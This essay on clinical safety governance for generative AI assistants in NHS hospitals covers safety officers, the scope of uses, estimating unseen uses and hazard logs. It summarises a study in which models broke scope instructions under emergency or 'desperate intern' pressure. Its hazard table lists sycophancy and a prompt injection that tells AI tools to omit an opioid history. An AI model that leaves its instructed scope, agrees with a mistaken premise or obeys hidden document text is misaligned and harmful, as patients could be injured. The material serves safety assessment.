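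The remaining unknown is the failure rate on tasks that nobody has tested. The trust can measure this rate without the supplier's help, but only for tasks it thinks to test. For example, a pharmacist can find out how often the assistant gets children's doses wrong by writing questions with known answers and counting the errors.

### Signing for another company's evidence

Clinicians rely on other people's evidence every day. When a pharmacist dispenses a licensed medicine, a regulator has already examined the trial results. But if an assistant is not a medical device, nobody outside the companies and the hospital has to examine its safety case, so the hospital's CSO may be the first independent reader.

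For the signature to be useful, the clinical safety officer (CSO) would record with it the model version, the tests the seller ran, the tests the trust ran, and the approved uses that neither had tested. The CSO would also record which claims they accepted on the seller's word alone. If the seller cannot say which model version it tested, the CSO should record that as a gap rather than assume a version.

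Some CSOs do not get to read the evidence. HSSIB heard that some manufacturers refuse to share documents before a trust signs the contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property, and sometimes ask for a non-disclosure agreement even afterwards. Trusts often leave their CSOs to sort this out. A non-disclosure agreement can also stop a CSO from discussing the product with a colleague at another hospital that uses it, which is one of the few ways to find out what the manufacturer has left out.

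### One clinician and every specialty

An anaesthetist who serves as clinical safety officer (CSO) is well placed to judge a wrong dose of morphine but much less able to judge advice about epilepsy drugs in pregnancy. This is manageable for most hospital software because the team knows in advance which specialties will use it, but a chat assistant will get questions from every specialty from its first day.

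HSSIB describes a trust that changed the adult set-up of its prescribing system so that staff could use it for children, without a clear and consistent understanding of the hazards this introduced. Felicity, a four-year-old girl, received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting, on five occasions over one weekend. A later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. The trust had to change the system's settings before staff could use it for children, but staff can start using a chat assistant on a children's ward without anyone changing anything.

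One remedy is to appoint specialty leads who work under a single CSO. In the invented trust, a senior pharmacist could take charge of hazards involving doses, and a paediatrician those involving children. The CSO would check that the leads judged risk by the same criteria and would approve the hazard log as a whole. Keeping one CSO is important because a hazard such as a missing allergy belongs to every specialty, and each lead might leave it to the others.

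Appointing specialty leads answers the objection only for uses the trust knows about. The trust won't involve an obstetrician, for example, until someone notices that midwives are using the assistant. The leads also need time away from patients. Staff told HSSIB that it was already hard to release clinicians from patient care for prescribing projects, and a general assistant could need a lead from every department. A trust with few people to spare would do better to approve a few uses and assess them properly.

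### Responsibility without authority

If an assistant harms a patient, the CSO's name is on the documents. But the CSO cannot make the seller fix a fault and has no dealings with the base-model supplier, so the worry is that everyone else can blame the CSO for problems the CSO could not fix. One CSO told HSSIB that procurement teams may not insist on seeing safety documents before they buy, and that healthcare organisations often find afterwards that they have no leverage to enforce compliance.

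A right to refuse or suspend release would give the CSO some authority inside the hospital. On paper the CSO can already refuse, because the safety case report needs the CSO's approval. But if executives make the final decision, as NHS England's team described it, they can overrule the CSO or press for a quick approval. A trust could write into its policy that no system goes live without the CSO's approval, that the CSO may suspend a use at once, and that only a named executive can reverse the suspension and must give written reasons.

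This power is easier to use on some systems than on others. Once a trust relies on an assistant for 2,000 discharge summaries a week, switching it off sends that work back to doctors the same afternoon, so a CSO will hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. Suspending only the dose questions would be less disruptive, but the trust cannot simply block them, so the CSO would have to rely on telling staff not to ask them.

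Contracts can extend the CSO's authority to the seller. A trust can ask to see the full safety case before it signs, and the contract can require the seller to give notice of any change to the model, send an updated safety case after each change, and respond to safety reports by a deadline. Trust staff told HSSIB that if a supplier promises to meet a requirement later, the contract needs to include a date, because otherwise the trust has no leverage. Large buyers can go further. Under its rules for suppliers of GP software, NHS England will not certify that a company complies with the clinical safety standard until the company has a CSO.

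A single trust has much less bargaining power, and a seller cannot promise terms that its own supplier will not provide. If the base-model supplier gives two weeks' notice of a new model, the seller cannot promise the trust a month's notice. Contract terms therefore help most when many hospitals ask for the same ones, which is an argument for negotiating them nationally.

Board-level accountability addresses blame more directly. A named executive signs the decision to accept the residual risk after reading a list of what is unknown about the system. HSSIB advises trusts to make sure their executive teams know they are responsible for digital clinical safety, which suggests that some do not. The signature adds no information about the model, but it puts the decision with the person who controls the budget and can decide not to renew the contract.

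### Outsourcing and protected time

Many CSOs do the work alongside a clinical job. *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (Digital Health, 2025) summarises a 2024 survey of CSOs by the CSO Council, a professional network. Respondents reported too little capacity for risk management, too little support from senior leaders and poor understanding of why the role matters. Pressure to finish quickly could then lead to a "tick-box" approach. CSOs have an interest in describing their job as under-resourced, but HSSIB independently reached a similar finding. It also found that trusts interpret the CSO's responsibilities differently.

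Some organisations have had nobody in the role. In Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk*, a member of the CSO Council gives this as the reason for poor enforcement of the standards.

A language model adds to the workload because its output varies, so someone has to keep reading it. If the invented trust's CSO compares 50 draft summaries a week with the patients' notes, at ten minutes each, the work takes more than eight hours, about a full working day, and covers 2.5% of the drafts. That leaves no time for the dose questions or the trust's other systems. A specialty lead or trained reviewer could do much of the reading, but the trust would still have to pay for those hours.

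Some organisations hire an outside firm to fill the role. Safehand says in *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?* that it represents the continuing clinical safety interests of more than 160 manufacturers and healthcare organisations. A start-up with six employees is unlikely to have its own clinician with risk management training, and a consultant who writes safety cases every week will know hazards that a newcomer would miss. An outsider may also find it easier to tell a company that its product is not ready.

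Outsourcing the CSO role suits manufacturers better than hospitals. A hospital's CSO is most useful for knowing what happens on the wards, and a contractor who visits once a quarter is unlikely to hear that junior doctors have started asking the assistant about doses. Using the same firm for both the manufacturer and the hospital creates another problem, because the hospital's CSO is supposed to take a fresh look at the work of the manufacturer's CSO. A trust can avoid most of these problems by paying a consultant to draft and advise while one of its own clinicians remains the CSO.

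### The 2026 consultation on the role

NHS England asked about most of these problems in its consultation on the standards. It asked whether the standards should still require a CSO, whether they should define the role further, and whether they should add a defined supporting role and clearer responsibilities for related roles.

NHS England also asked whether experienced people who are not registered professionals should be able to become CSOs, either after extra clinical safety training or under the supervision of a registered professional. Language models strengthen the case for this, because a software tester or statistician may be better than most doctors at designing tests of a model and seeing what the results leave out. But a tester may not recognise that a plausible sentence about stopping a blood thinner is dangerous, and has no professional registration to cite when resisting an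 executive who wants a quick signature. The proposed supporting role fits better, since a clinician could keep the final judgement while a technical deputy took charge of testing.

The options in the question about support for CSOs included protected time, backing from senior leaders and access to technical expertise. They did not include the power to stop a release or a right to information from suppliers, so respondents who wanted either had to write it in.

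Flashman argued in his submission that CSOs need "time, authority and protection", none of which the role has ever had. He also wants to give patients a place in the process and to connect digital incident data to national learning. Protection matters particularly when a product is popular. Suspending an assistant that saves every doctor an hour a day will make a CSO unpopular with colleagues, and a CSO whose job is at risk is less likely to do it.

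### Committees in the United States

American advice gives a committee the role that the English standards give a named clinician. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that each health system have an AI governance body to set the rules and keep an inventory of every clinical AI tool in use. For each tool, a deployment team that includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software assesses the risks and proposes controls. A separate governance team, if possible sharing no members with the deployment team, then reviews the proposal.

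Named people are still needed alongside the committee. Joyce and colleagues want specific individuals to be responsible for each tool's controls, incidents and version updates. They also want it to be clear who is accountable for final safety decisions, but do not require that person to be a clinician. At Duke Health, the North Carolina hospital group where Economou works, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. When staff report an incident that may involve AI, a clinical reviewer investigates it with the owners.

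This arrangement has advantages for a general-purpose model. Bryan Health, another American health system, has separate groups for clinical, IT and security, legal, quality and data questions, each with its own 12-question assessment. No single CSO could cover all of those areas. Separating the people who want a tool from those who review it also eases pressure from the first group, which a CSO may have to resist alone.

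So far the support for such committees comes from a workshop and from discussions with health systems, companies and regulators, not from evidence that patients are safer under them. Joyce and colleagues say that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking in practice. A committee also doesn't solve the problem of uses that nobody listed. For broad-purpose AI, Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining the range of uses and assessing safety across it, but accept that users decide on the use each time. They also say hospitals should require suppliers to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety, which resembles the English remedies.

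English trusts can set up such a committee and still meet the standards, as long as they also have a CSO. In the invented trust, a committee that included a pharmacist, a paediatrician, a data specialist and a named executive could decide whether to approve the assistant for questions about doses. The CSO would need the power to act without waiting for the committee, because if it met monthly, doctors could ask the assistant for hundreds of doses before the next meeting.

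## Setting the scope when uses are not designed in advance

A CSO or a committee can approve only a use that somebody has described, and the standards call for that description before release. The Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) includes in the scope of DCB0160 "all clinical functionality which could potentially cause harm to patients". A chat assistant has no settled clinical functions until staff start typing clinical requests, so the team has to define the scope before it can know which functions to include.

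### How many clinicians use chatbots, and for what

The best British evidence comes from general practice. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a study led by Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, found that 25% of 1,005 UK GPs surveyed in January 2025 said they used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice. A similar survey the year before found 20%, according to Digital Health's *One in five GPs using AI tools in clinical practice* (2024). Of the 2025 users, 35% used the tools to generate documentation after appointments and 27% to suggest diagnoses. The respondents were members of a website for doctors, so they may not represent all GPs.

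Among the 249 GPs who used the tools, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to do so, only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had no professional training in the tools. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) quotes Blease as saying that doctors use these systems "because they help — not because anyone told them to". Nuffield Trust's *AI* describes a larger survey from summer 2025, which found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in clinical practice. Only 13% of all respondents used tools supplied to them, which suggests that many of the other users had found their own.

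In early 2026, 72% of American doctors who answered the question in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI of some kind in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. About 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The survey also found that 9% did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The association asked doctors to choose from a list of 17 uses, so it could not discover uses that were not on the list. A hospital that surveys its staff with a fixed list will have the same problem.

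A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 analysed the questions clinicians typed rather than relying on their recall. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) summarises the work, which covered about 950,000 American clinicians and 270 million questions to OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. The share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% to 88% across groups of clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the paper. The highest share was in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of patient, so that figure may partly reflect how the researchers defined the specialties.

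OpenEvidence is a medical product, and three of the study's authors work for the company. A general assistant on an office computer will get a different mix of requests, with more letters and fewer treatment decisions. Still, the study shows what many clinicians ask when a tool will answer them. Questions from outside a clinician's own field matter most for a safety case, because clinicians are less able to catch wrong answers there.

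### Whether an instruction keeps a model within its scope

A trust could try to enforce its scope by writing it into the assistant's standing instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested such instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised it as a device. The models could offer supporting information, but had to avoid specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in time-critical emergencies.

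The researchers then asked each model about preventive care for a hypothetical patient, and next about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 answers per model to each kind of request.

Both models followed the instruction on preventive care, at least in their final answers. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave advice specific enough to make the product a device. After the intern's plea, the figures were 80% and 36%. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That judgment seems generous, since they list aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, neither of which it treats.

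*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, the later version of this work published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, is a small study of models from May 2024. Emergencies are the hardest case for such an instruction, and current models may follow it more reliably. A trust can find out by putting a similar set of questions to its own assistant and repeating them whenever the supplier changes the model. Until it has done so, it should not rely on a prompt instruction to set the scope of its safety case. A refusal is also not always the safe outcome, because a nurse who asks about anaphylaxis and gets a refusal has lost time.

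### Four ways to draw the scope

Writing a safety case for each use follows the standards most closely. The case for discharge summaries specifies the task, the users and the check, and a CSO can test all of it. But the work grows with each use the trust finds. If, to take invented figures, each case needs four days from the CSO and the trust finds 30 clinical uses, the cases take 120 working days. That is more than half a year's work for one clinician, before anyone updates a case after a model change. This approach also misses conversations that move between uses, such as one that starts with a discharge summary and ends with a question about the dose in it. When the approach fails, uses queue for a safety case while staff carry on with them for months.

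A trust can group uses by function and write one safety case for each group, rather than one for each use. The groups are transcribing, summarising, drafting, advising and acting, where acting means that the assistant does something itself, such as ordering a test. Uses within a group tend to go wrong in similar ways. For instance, any summary can leave something out, whatever the specialty. Five cases are manageable, although each needs evidence from a wider range of patients than a case for a single use. The grouping does not account for clinical variation within a group. For example, summarising the notes of a healthy adult after a knee operation is much safer than summarising the drug history of a premature baby.

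An output can also cross from one class into another. A draft letter that proposes stopping a blood thinner, when the doctor had not mentioned doing so, contains advice, and Weissman and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction alone may not prevent this. When a scope based on classes fails, unrequested recommendations appear in documents that the trust approved as summaries or drafts. Reviewers can at least detect the failure by looking for these recommendations.

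A third option is to write one case for the whole platform and forbid clinical use by default. The NHS took roughly this approach with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The *M365 Copilot Pilot Acceptable Use Policy* told staff not to use it in clinical scenarios, and Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Use cases for M365 Copilot* limited clinical staff to non-clinical administration. Mersey Care's interim guidance, *Embracing AI Responsibly*, goes further and forbids staff to summarise clinical content with Copilot. Anyone who wants to use an AI tool clinically must contact the trust's digital clinical team, and the tool needs a DCB0160 assessment before use.

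This option requires little paperwork, and the exceptions arrive one at a time. Its main drawback is that staff who comply lose the help. The boundary is also hard to maintain, because NHS England expects staff to use Copilot for patient letters and discharge, which a doctor could reasonably read as permission for the work that Mersey Care forbids.

Prohibition also affects what the trust learns. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that an outright ban is probably impractical and risks driving use underground, beyond oversight. They borrow the idea of harm reduction from public health, where it means making a risky behaviour safer without insisting that people stop. They don't measure what bans do in hospitals, but they identify how a ban would fail: staff don't report clinical problems because doing so means admitting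 to a forbidden use. A year without reported incidents should therefore give a CSO little reassurance.

The last option is to treat the assistant as an office tool, like a word processor, and write no safety case. This saves work until something goes wrong. Trusts that take this view usually rely on a rule about data, such as the ban in University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* on entering patient or confidential information. This protects privacy, but a doctor can ask for the dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, in a patient with kidney failure without typing anything confidential, and the answer can still harm the patient. An investigator looking into the prescribing error would then find that nobody had assessed the tool that produced the dose. NHS England has a safety case and a hazard log even for Copilot, so a trust would struggle to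 defend having neither for a tool that drafts discharge summaries.

The most workable arrangement for the invented trust combines three of these. A short platform case covers problems common to every use, such as an outage or a change of model, and forbids clinical use that the trust has not approved. Summarising and drafting are covered by a case for each class of function, since a clinician can usually check the output against the source text. Each use that gives advice or takes action has its own case, because the clinician may have nothing to check the output against or no time to intervene. This keeps the number of cases small enough to maintain, but it works only if the trust knows how its staff are using the model.

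### Finding the uses that staff have found

Under European device law, a maker states a device's intended use and then looks for its risks. In *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) propose a "backward" method, in which the maker first considers different possible uses, with their risks and trade-offs, and then formulates the intended use. They propose it for makers of medical models, but it suits a hospital even better, because the hospital can observe real uses instead of having to imagine them.

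*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to track "off-label" use (use outside the approved purpose) among the obstacles to monitoring these models. This is a serious obstacle for a regulator, but a hospital that licenses its own assistant may have the conversations on its own system. NHS England says that Copilot stores prompts and responses in each user's mailbox, inside the organisation's Microsoft account. It also advises organisations to audit how people use the tool.

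Sampling staff conversations with the model is the most direct way to find uses, but also the most intrusive. The conversations may contain patients' details, and staff may have typed things they would not say to a manager. The trust should first complete a data protection impact assessment and consult its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patient information confidential. It should also tell staff and patients that sampling takes place. Software can then draw conversations at random from the whole hospital and remove names before a small team of clinicians reads them. The team records only the type of use and any immediate danger, and the trust deletes the sample afterwards. Managers should have no access to the sample to discipline staff, since doctors who expect punishment will switch to their own phones.

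Reading 1,000 conversations at a minute each takes about 17 hours. A language model could sort them first, as in the *JAMA* study, and clinicians could then check a portion of its labels and everything it marks as uncertain.

The sample cannot include anything that staff do elsewhere. Each NHS trust typically starts with about 2,000 Copilot licences, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England announces Microsoft 365 Copilot roll out*, so in a large trust many staff will have no licence and may use a personal account. In Health Tech World's *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (2026), Helen Hughes, chief executive of Patient Safety Learning, writes that AI is present in almost any NHS organisation, sometimes as a pilot someone is quietly running on their own initiative. An anonymous survey is the best way to find out about these uses. It should ask people to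 describe the last few things they asked an AI tool, on any device, because a question about "clinical decision-making" makes it easy to answer no.

Incident reports help identify uses that have already caused problems. HSSIB found that reports about prescribing errors rarely explain the software's role, so the trust should ask on its incident form whether anyone consulted an AI tool. The IT department can list the trust's custom assistants, which Microsoft says trusts can build in Copilot Studio.

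### A register for the invented trust

The trust records every use it finds in the register of uses, with a decision and a date. The entries below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Use | How the trust found it | Decision | Date (2026) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge summaries | Planned before launch | Approved | 7 September | A doctor checks each draft against the notes and signs it |
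| Asking about drug doses | 14 of 1,000 sampled conversations | Under assessment; staff must stop meanwhile | 26 October | Staff use the hospital's formulary while pharmacists test the assistant's answers |
| Summarising overnight notes before a ward round | 23 of 1,000 sampled conversations | Under assessment; staff may continue meanwhile | 26 October | The doctor also reads the nursing notes and alerts |
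| Rewriting general advice leaflets in plain English | Staff survey | Approved | 2 November | A clinician checks each leaflet before patients receive it |
| Interpreting between a nurse and a patient | Incident report | Forbidden | 9 November | Staff book an interpreter |

Marking a use "under assessment" is dangerous if staff don't know whether they may continue it in the meantime, so the register has to include this. The trust lets doctors keep summarising overnight notes because they can open the originals with one click. Moëll and Sand Aronsson use almost the same task as a hypothetical example of a useful but risky one, in which an intern who reads only the summary misses a brief fall in a patient's oxygen level. The condition in the register addresses that risk.

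The trust suspends the dose questions, which have no such originals, but does not mark them as forbidden, because the pharmacists may find that the answers are reliable for some drugs and adult patients, or that the assistant could quote the formulary directly. If dose questions still make up 14 conversations in 1,000 in the next sample, the instruction has failed. A fall to zero is harder to interpret, because doctors may be using either the formulary or their phones instead, and only the staff survey can show which.

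The register also needs a rule for deciding when two conversations are the same use. A practical rule is to group them if the same hazards and controls apply. Under this rule, a request to shorten a discharge summary does not need its own row, but a question about a child's dose does, because a wrong dose in a child can have different causes from one in an adult and needs a different specialist to assess it.

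### Estimating what the trust has not found

A sample also gives some information about uses outside it. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type not in the sample. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 12 types of use appear once each in 1,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation is of an unseen type is about 1.2%.

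Of the 1,000 conversations, 12 are of a type that appears nowhere else in the sample. If the conversations had arrived in random order, the probability that the last one was of a type new to the team would therefore be 12 in 1,000. The method works because this is a good guide to the probability that conversation 1,001 will be of a new type.

Let *pᵢ* be the share of all conversations that belong to type *i*, and let *N* be the sample size. The expected chance that the next conversation is of an unseen type is the sum over all types of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by *N*, is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1). Each term in the second sum has one fewer factor of (1 − *pᵢ*), so the rule overstates the chance on average, but by no more than 1/*N*, which is 0.1 percentage points here.

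Suppose the invented trust's staff hold 10,000 conversations a week with the assistant. At the estimated 1.2%, about 120 of these would be of types that are not in the sample. They might all belong to one use or to dozens. The estimate is also subject to random variation. Another sample of 1,000 could easily have contained 7 types seen once, or 19, so the true figure might be below 1% or close to 2%. A use that accounts for one conversation in 1,000 would occur about ten times a week at the trust, and a sample of this size has a 37% chance of missing it.

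The estimate covers only frequency, and a rare use can be the most dangerous one in the hospital. The team can refine the estimate slightly by counting only the clinical types among those seen once. If 5 of the 12 are clinical, the chance that the next conversation is a clinical use of an unseen type is about 0.5%, which amounts to about 50 conversations a week.

The rule assumes that the sample is random, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that the team sorts conversations consistently. Each assumption can fail in a hospital:

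- If the team samples two wards that volunteered, the estimate applies to those wards. Midwives' questions will be missing if no maternity ward took part.
- New doctors start in August, winter brings different patients, and a new model may handle images or tables that the old one could not. An estimate from June will then be too low.
- If the team puts every clinical question into one type called "advice", few types will appear only once and the estimate will fall close to zero. If each drug counts as a separate type, the estimate could rise to 20% on the same data. The team has to fix its rule for grouping before it reads the sample.
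- Conversations on personal phones have no chance of selection, so the estimate leaves them out entirely.

A second sample can test the first estimate. If the estimate was right and use has not changed, about 12 of the next 1,000 conversations should be of types absent from the first sample. If the team finds 40, use is changing faster than the register is being updated, and the trust should sample more often.

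### Whether the scope can ever be complete

The estimate will never reach zero. One objection is that a safety case applies only within its scope, so if the trust knows that staff use the assistant in ways it has not described, it also knows that the safety case does not cover the system as they use it. On this view, a better register only documents the problem.

One reply is that hospital software has always been used in ways its designers did not plan. Staff type messages to one another into free-text boxes meant for something else, and HSSIB described a trust that used an adult prescribing set-up for children. This has not ruled out safety cases for electronic records. Hospitals look for such uses, assess the ones that matter and forbid the rest. NHS England warns in its advice on Copilot that large language models "can introduce new functions unintentionally" and that users can go beyond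 the intended use, and its remedy is to keep monitoring use.

Much of the difference between a chat assistant and a record system is one of degree. The assistant will have more unplanned uses, in more specialties, and they will appear within days. Its functions can also change when the supplier replaces the model, as ordinary software can change with an update. A hospital can deal with these differences by sampling more often and giving the CSO more time. The assistant is easier to supervise in one respect, because staff write down what they want from it. This lets the hospital apply a Good–Turing estimate to unplanned uses, which it cannot do for a paper chart.

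When staff misuse a record system, the clinical content still comes from a person, though the software may lose it or store or display it in the wrong place. When a doctor asks a chat assistant for a dose in a use nobody planned for, the software can replace clinical judgement by producing the dose itself, and there may be no person who ever judged that dose to be right.

An assistant is also easier than a record system to use outside its scope. Using a record system for something it was not built for usually takes effort, such as putting a note in the wrong field or relying on a workaround that colleagues notice and complain about. That effort limits how far the practice spreads and gives the safety team a chance to hear of it. The assistant answers questions outside its scope as readily and fluently as approved ones, so nothing alerts users that they have left it. A trust can reintroduce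 some friction, for instance by making the assistant add a link to the formulary whenever a reply contains a dose that was not in the source text.

The objection therefore succeeds against a safety case that claims the whole assistant is acceptably safe. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that the approved uses are acceptably safe under stated conditions and that the trust has a tested way of finding other uses before they become common. The trust can support that claim with its register and its estimate of unseen uses. It cannot offer any assurance about the 120 conversations a week that it has not classified, and the executive who accepts the residual risk should see that number.

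## Finding hazards and writing them in the log

For each use in its register, the trust has to work out how it could harm a patient and record the hazards in the hazard log. The established methods for finding hazards work reasonably well on a language model once someone has described the task. Teams more often make mistakes when writing the entry, because the best-known failures of language models are rarely hazards in themselves.

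### The parts of an entry

A good model for the trust's log is *Transfers of Care (Discharge Summaries and Outpatient Letter Standards) Clinical Safety Report* (2017) by the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which sets out what discharge summaries and outpatient letters should contain. The report lists 35 hazards. In one, a GP cannot tell from a summary whether to continue a new medicine, or whether the hospital changed or stopped an old one, so the patient may receive the wrong medicine or none. The PRSB's main control is for hospitals to use electronic prescribing systems that pass medication details to the summary in a structured form. It rates the remaining risk as 3 out of 5.

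A full entry has nine parts:

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The situation in which a patient could come to harm |
| Causes | The failures, by software or people, that could lead to it |
| Clinical effect | The injury or illness that could follow |
| Existing controls | Measures already in place when the team first rates the risk |
| Initial rating | Severity and likelihood with only those measures |
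| Further controls | Measures the team adds |
| Residual rating | Severity and likelihood with all the measures in place |
| Owner | The person who must make sure the controls happen |
| Status | Open, closed or transferred, with a date |

Organisations fill in the columns for existing controls and initial risk very differently, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), partly because the standards do not define "existing controls". If an assistant relies on a doctor's signature as a check, a trust that counts the signature as an existing control will record a lower initial risk than a trust that adds it later, and readers of the first trust's log will not see how much depends on that check.

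Two practices in Concentric's *Clinical safety case report* (2025) are worth copying. The company tags every control that the hospital has to carry out. Between ten and twelve of its 15 hazards include at least one such control, depending on how the hospital connects the software. The company also never reuses the number of an archived hazard, so a number in an old document always refers to the same hazard.

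### Why "the model hallucinates" is a cause

Writers of hazard logs often record causes or effects instead of hazards. For *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (2019), Sean White, then a safety engineer at NHS Digital, examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that manufacturers and care organisations had submitted. He found that 20 described causes, 27 described effects and two described both. None described a hazard or any harm to a patient. A typical description was the loss of a network connection. Even with the hazard's name and the clinical impact column included, only two of the 54 mentioned patient harm.

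White proposes writing each hazard as a chain of cause, effect, hazard and harm. In his example, software fails to save a patient's allergy to a shared record (cause), so the prescriber sees no allergy (effect). The patient then receives a medicine to which they are allergic (hazard) and goes into shock (harm). To find the hazard, the team starts at the point where care reaches the patient and works backwards. White uses "effect" to mean a change in information or care, but the clinical effect in a log is the injury. The entries below therefore include his "effect" in the description of the hazard.

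"The model hallucinates" belongs at the beginning of such a chain. An assistant might invent a patient's hobby or a patient's allergy, and one severity rating can't fit both. Rating the worst case makes every use of the assistant look unacceptable, while rating a typical case understates the danger of an invented allergy. The entry also has no clear owner, because a pharmacist would handle an invented dose and a ward manager an invented follow-up appointment.

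The standards define a hazard broadly enough to include a model that makes things up, but the team still has to choose a severity and a control, and it can't choose either until it has decided what happens to the patient as a result.

When White asked clinical safety officers to review the method, one worried that placing the hazard where a clinician treats the patient would make the clinician look like its source. White then added people to the list of possible causes and pointed out that they can pass on an error while doing their jobs correctly. In his illustration, software swaps the drug in a consultant's prescription, and a pharmacist and two nurses then follow procedure with no way of knowing what the consultant intended. A GP who reads a faulty discharge summary is in much the same position, but the hospital doctor who signs it has the notes to check it against.

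### Model failures as causes

The table lists eight model failures that can start such a chain, with invented examples.

| Cause | Example | Hazard it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A draft summary includes a penicillin allergy that the notes do not mention | A patient with a serious infection receives a less effective antibiotic |
| Omission | A draft leaves out that the ward stopped a blood thinner | The patient goes on taking it |
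| Inconsistency between runs | Two drafts from the same notes differ, and only one mentions a repeat blood test | Nobody arranges the test |
| Agreement with a user's mistaken premise (sycophancy) | A doctor asks about a patient's "daily" methotrexate, normally a weekly drug for arthritis, and the assistant calculates a daily dose | The patient takes a toxic amount |
| Instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection) | Invisible text in an uploaded letter tells AI tools to leave out a history of opioid dependence | The GP prescribes strong opioids |
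| Out-of-date knowledge | The assistant gives a dose that national guidance has since lowered | The patient receives too much |
| Weaker performance for some patient groups | The assistant summarises consultations less accurately when the patient spoke through an interpreter | The GP never learns of a symptom |
| Change of model version | A new model shortens medicine lists that the old one copied in full | The GP stops a medicine the patient still needs |

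Some of these failures can depend on how a question is worded. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,664 questions about patients' records, each in two wordings with the same meaning. In 38 pairs, about 2%, one answer was right and the other wrong. The test compared different wordings, not repeats of the same request, but two doctors rarely phrase a question alike. A reviewer who checks one good answer therefore can't assume the model will be right when the question is worded differently.

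Weaker performance for some patients may not show up in an average. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, describes patients in Rotherham who could not make themselves understood to their surgery's AI phone line. Some gave up and walked in, but any who stayed at home would have been harder to count.

A version change may not produce an error itself, but it can make any of the other failures more or less common. The team should therefore list it as an underlying cause wherever a rating relies on past tests.

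Many causes of hazards have nothing to do with the model. The PRSB lists staff carrying over outdated information from earlier records, clinicians forgetting to record critical data, and automatically filled fields burying important facts. An assistant that accurately summarises a wrong note still puts the patient at risk. A log for discharge summaries should therefore start from an ordinary one like the PRSB's and add the model failures to it. The PRSB expected software to make each hazard no more likely than it is with human transcription, which is a sensible comparison for a language model too.

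### Three methods applied to one step

The invented trust applies three methods to the step where the assistant reads the ward's notes and drafts the list of medication changes for the GP.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a hazard workshop that combines what-if questions with a checklist. It began in the chemical industry as a quicker alternative to HAZOP, according to *SWIFT*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence. A ward nurse might ask what happens if staff stopped a blood thinner overnight and only the nursing notes mention it. A pharmacist might ask about medicines from a private clinic that never reached the drug chart. A GP might point out that the practice sometimes renews a prescription before anyone has read the summary. An analyst working from a diagram would be unlikely to think of these hazards. However, White notes that the results depend heavily on the person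 running the workshop, and that people can spend a lot of time on trivial issues in a badly structured session.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is more mechanical. The team applies a set of guide words to each item in turn. White considers this effective for information systems, where the team can put a word such as "wrong" or "late" in front of each piece of information.

| Guide word | What happens to the list of changes | Hazard |
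|---|---|---|
| No | The draft has no list of changes | The GP continues all the old medicines |
| More | The list includes a change that the ward discussed but never made | The GP stops a medicine the patient needs |
| Less | The list gives new medicines but not stopped ones | The patient keeps taking a stopped blood thinner |
| Other than | The list gives 50 mg where the chart says 5 mg | The patient takes ten times the dose |
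| Late | The list arrives after the practice has renewed the old prescription | The patient takes the old and new medicines together |

Working through guide words is tedious, but it makes the team consider possibilities nobody would otherwise have raised. "More" is useful here because a change that was only discussed looks plausible to a doctor who remembers the discussion. The method's weakness is that the team examines the list in isolation, and the list can be accurate when the hazard is elsewhere.

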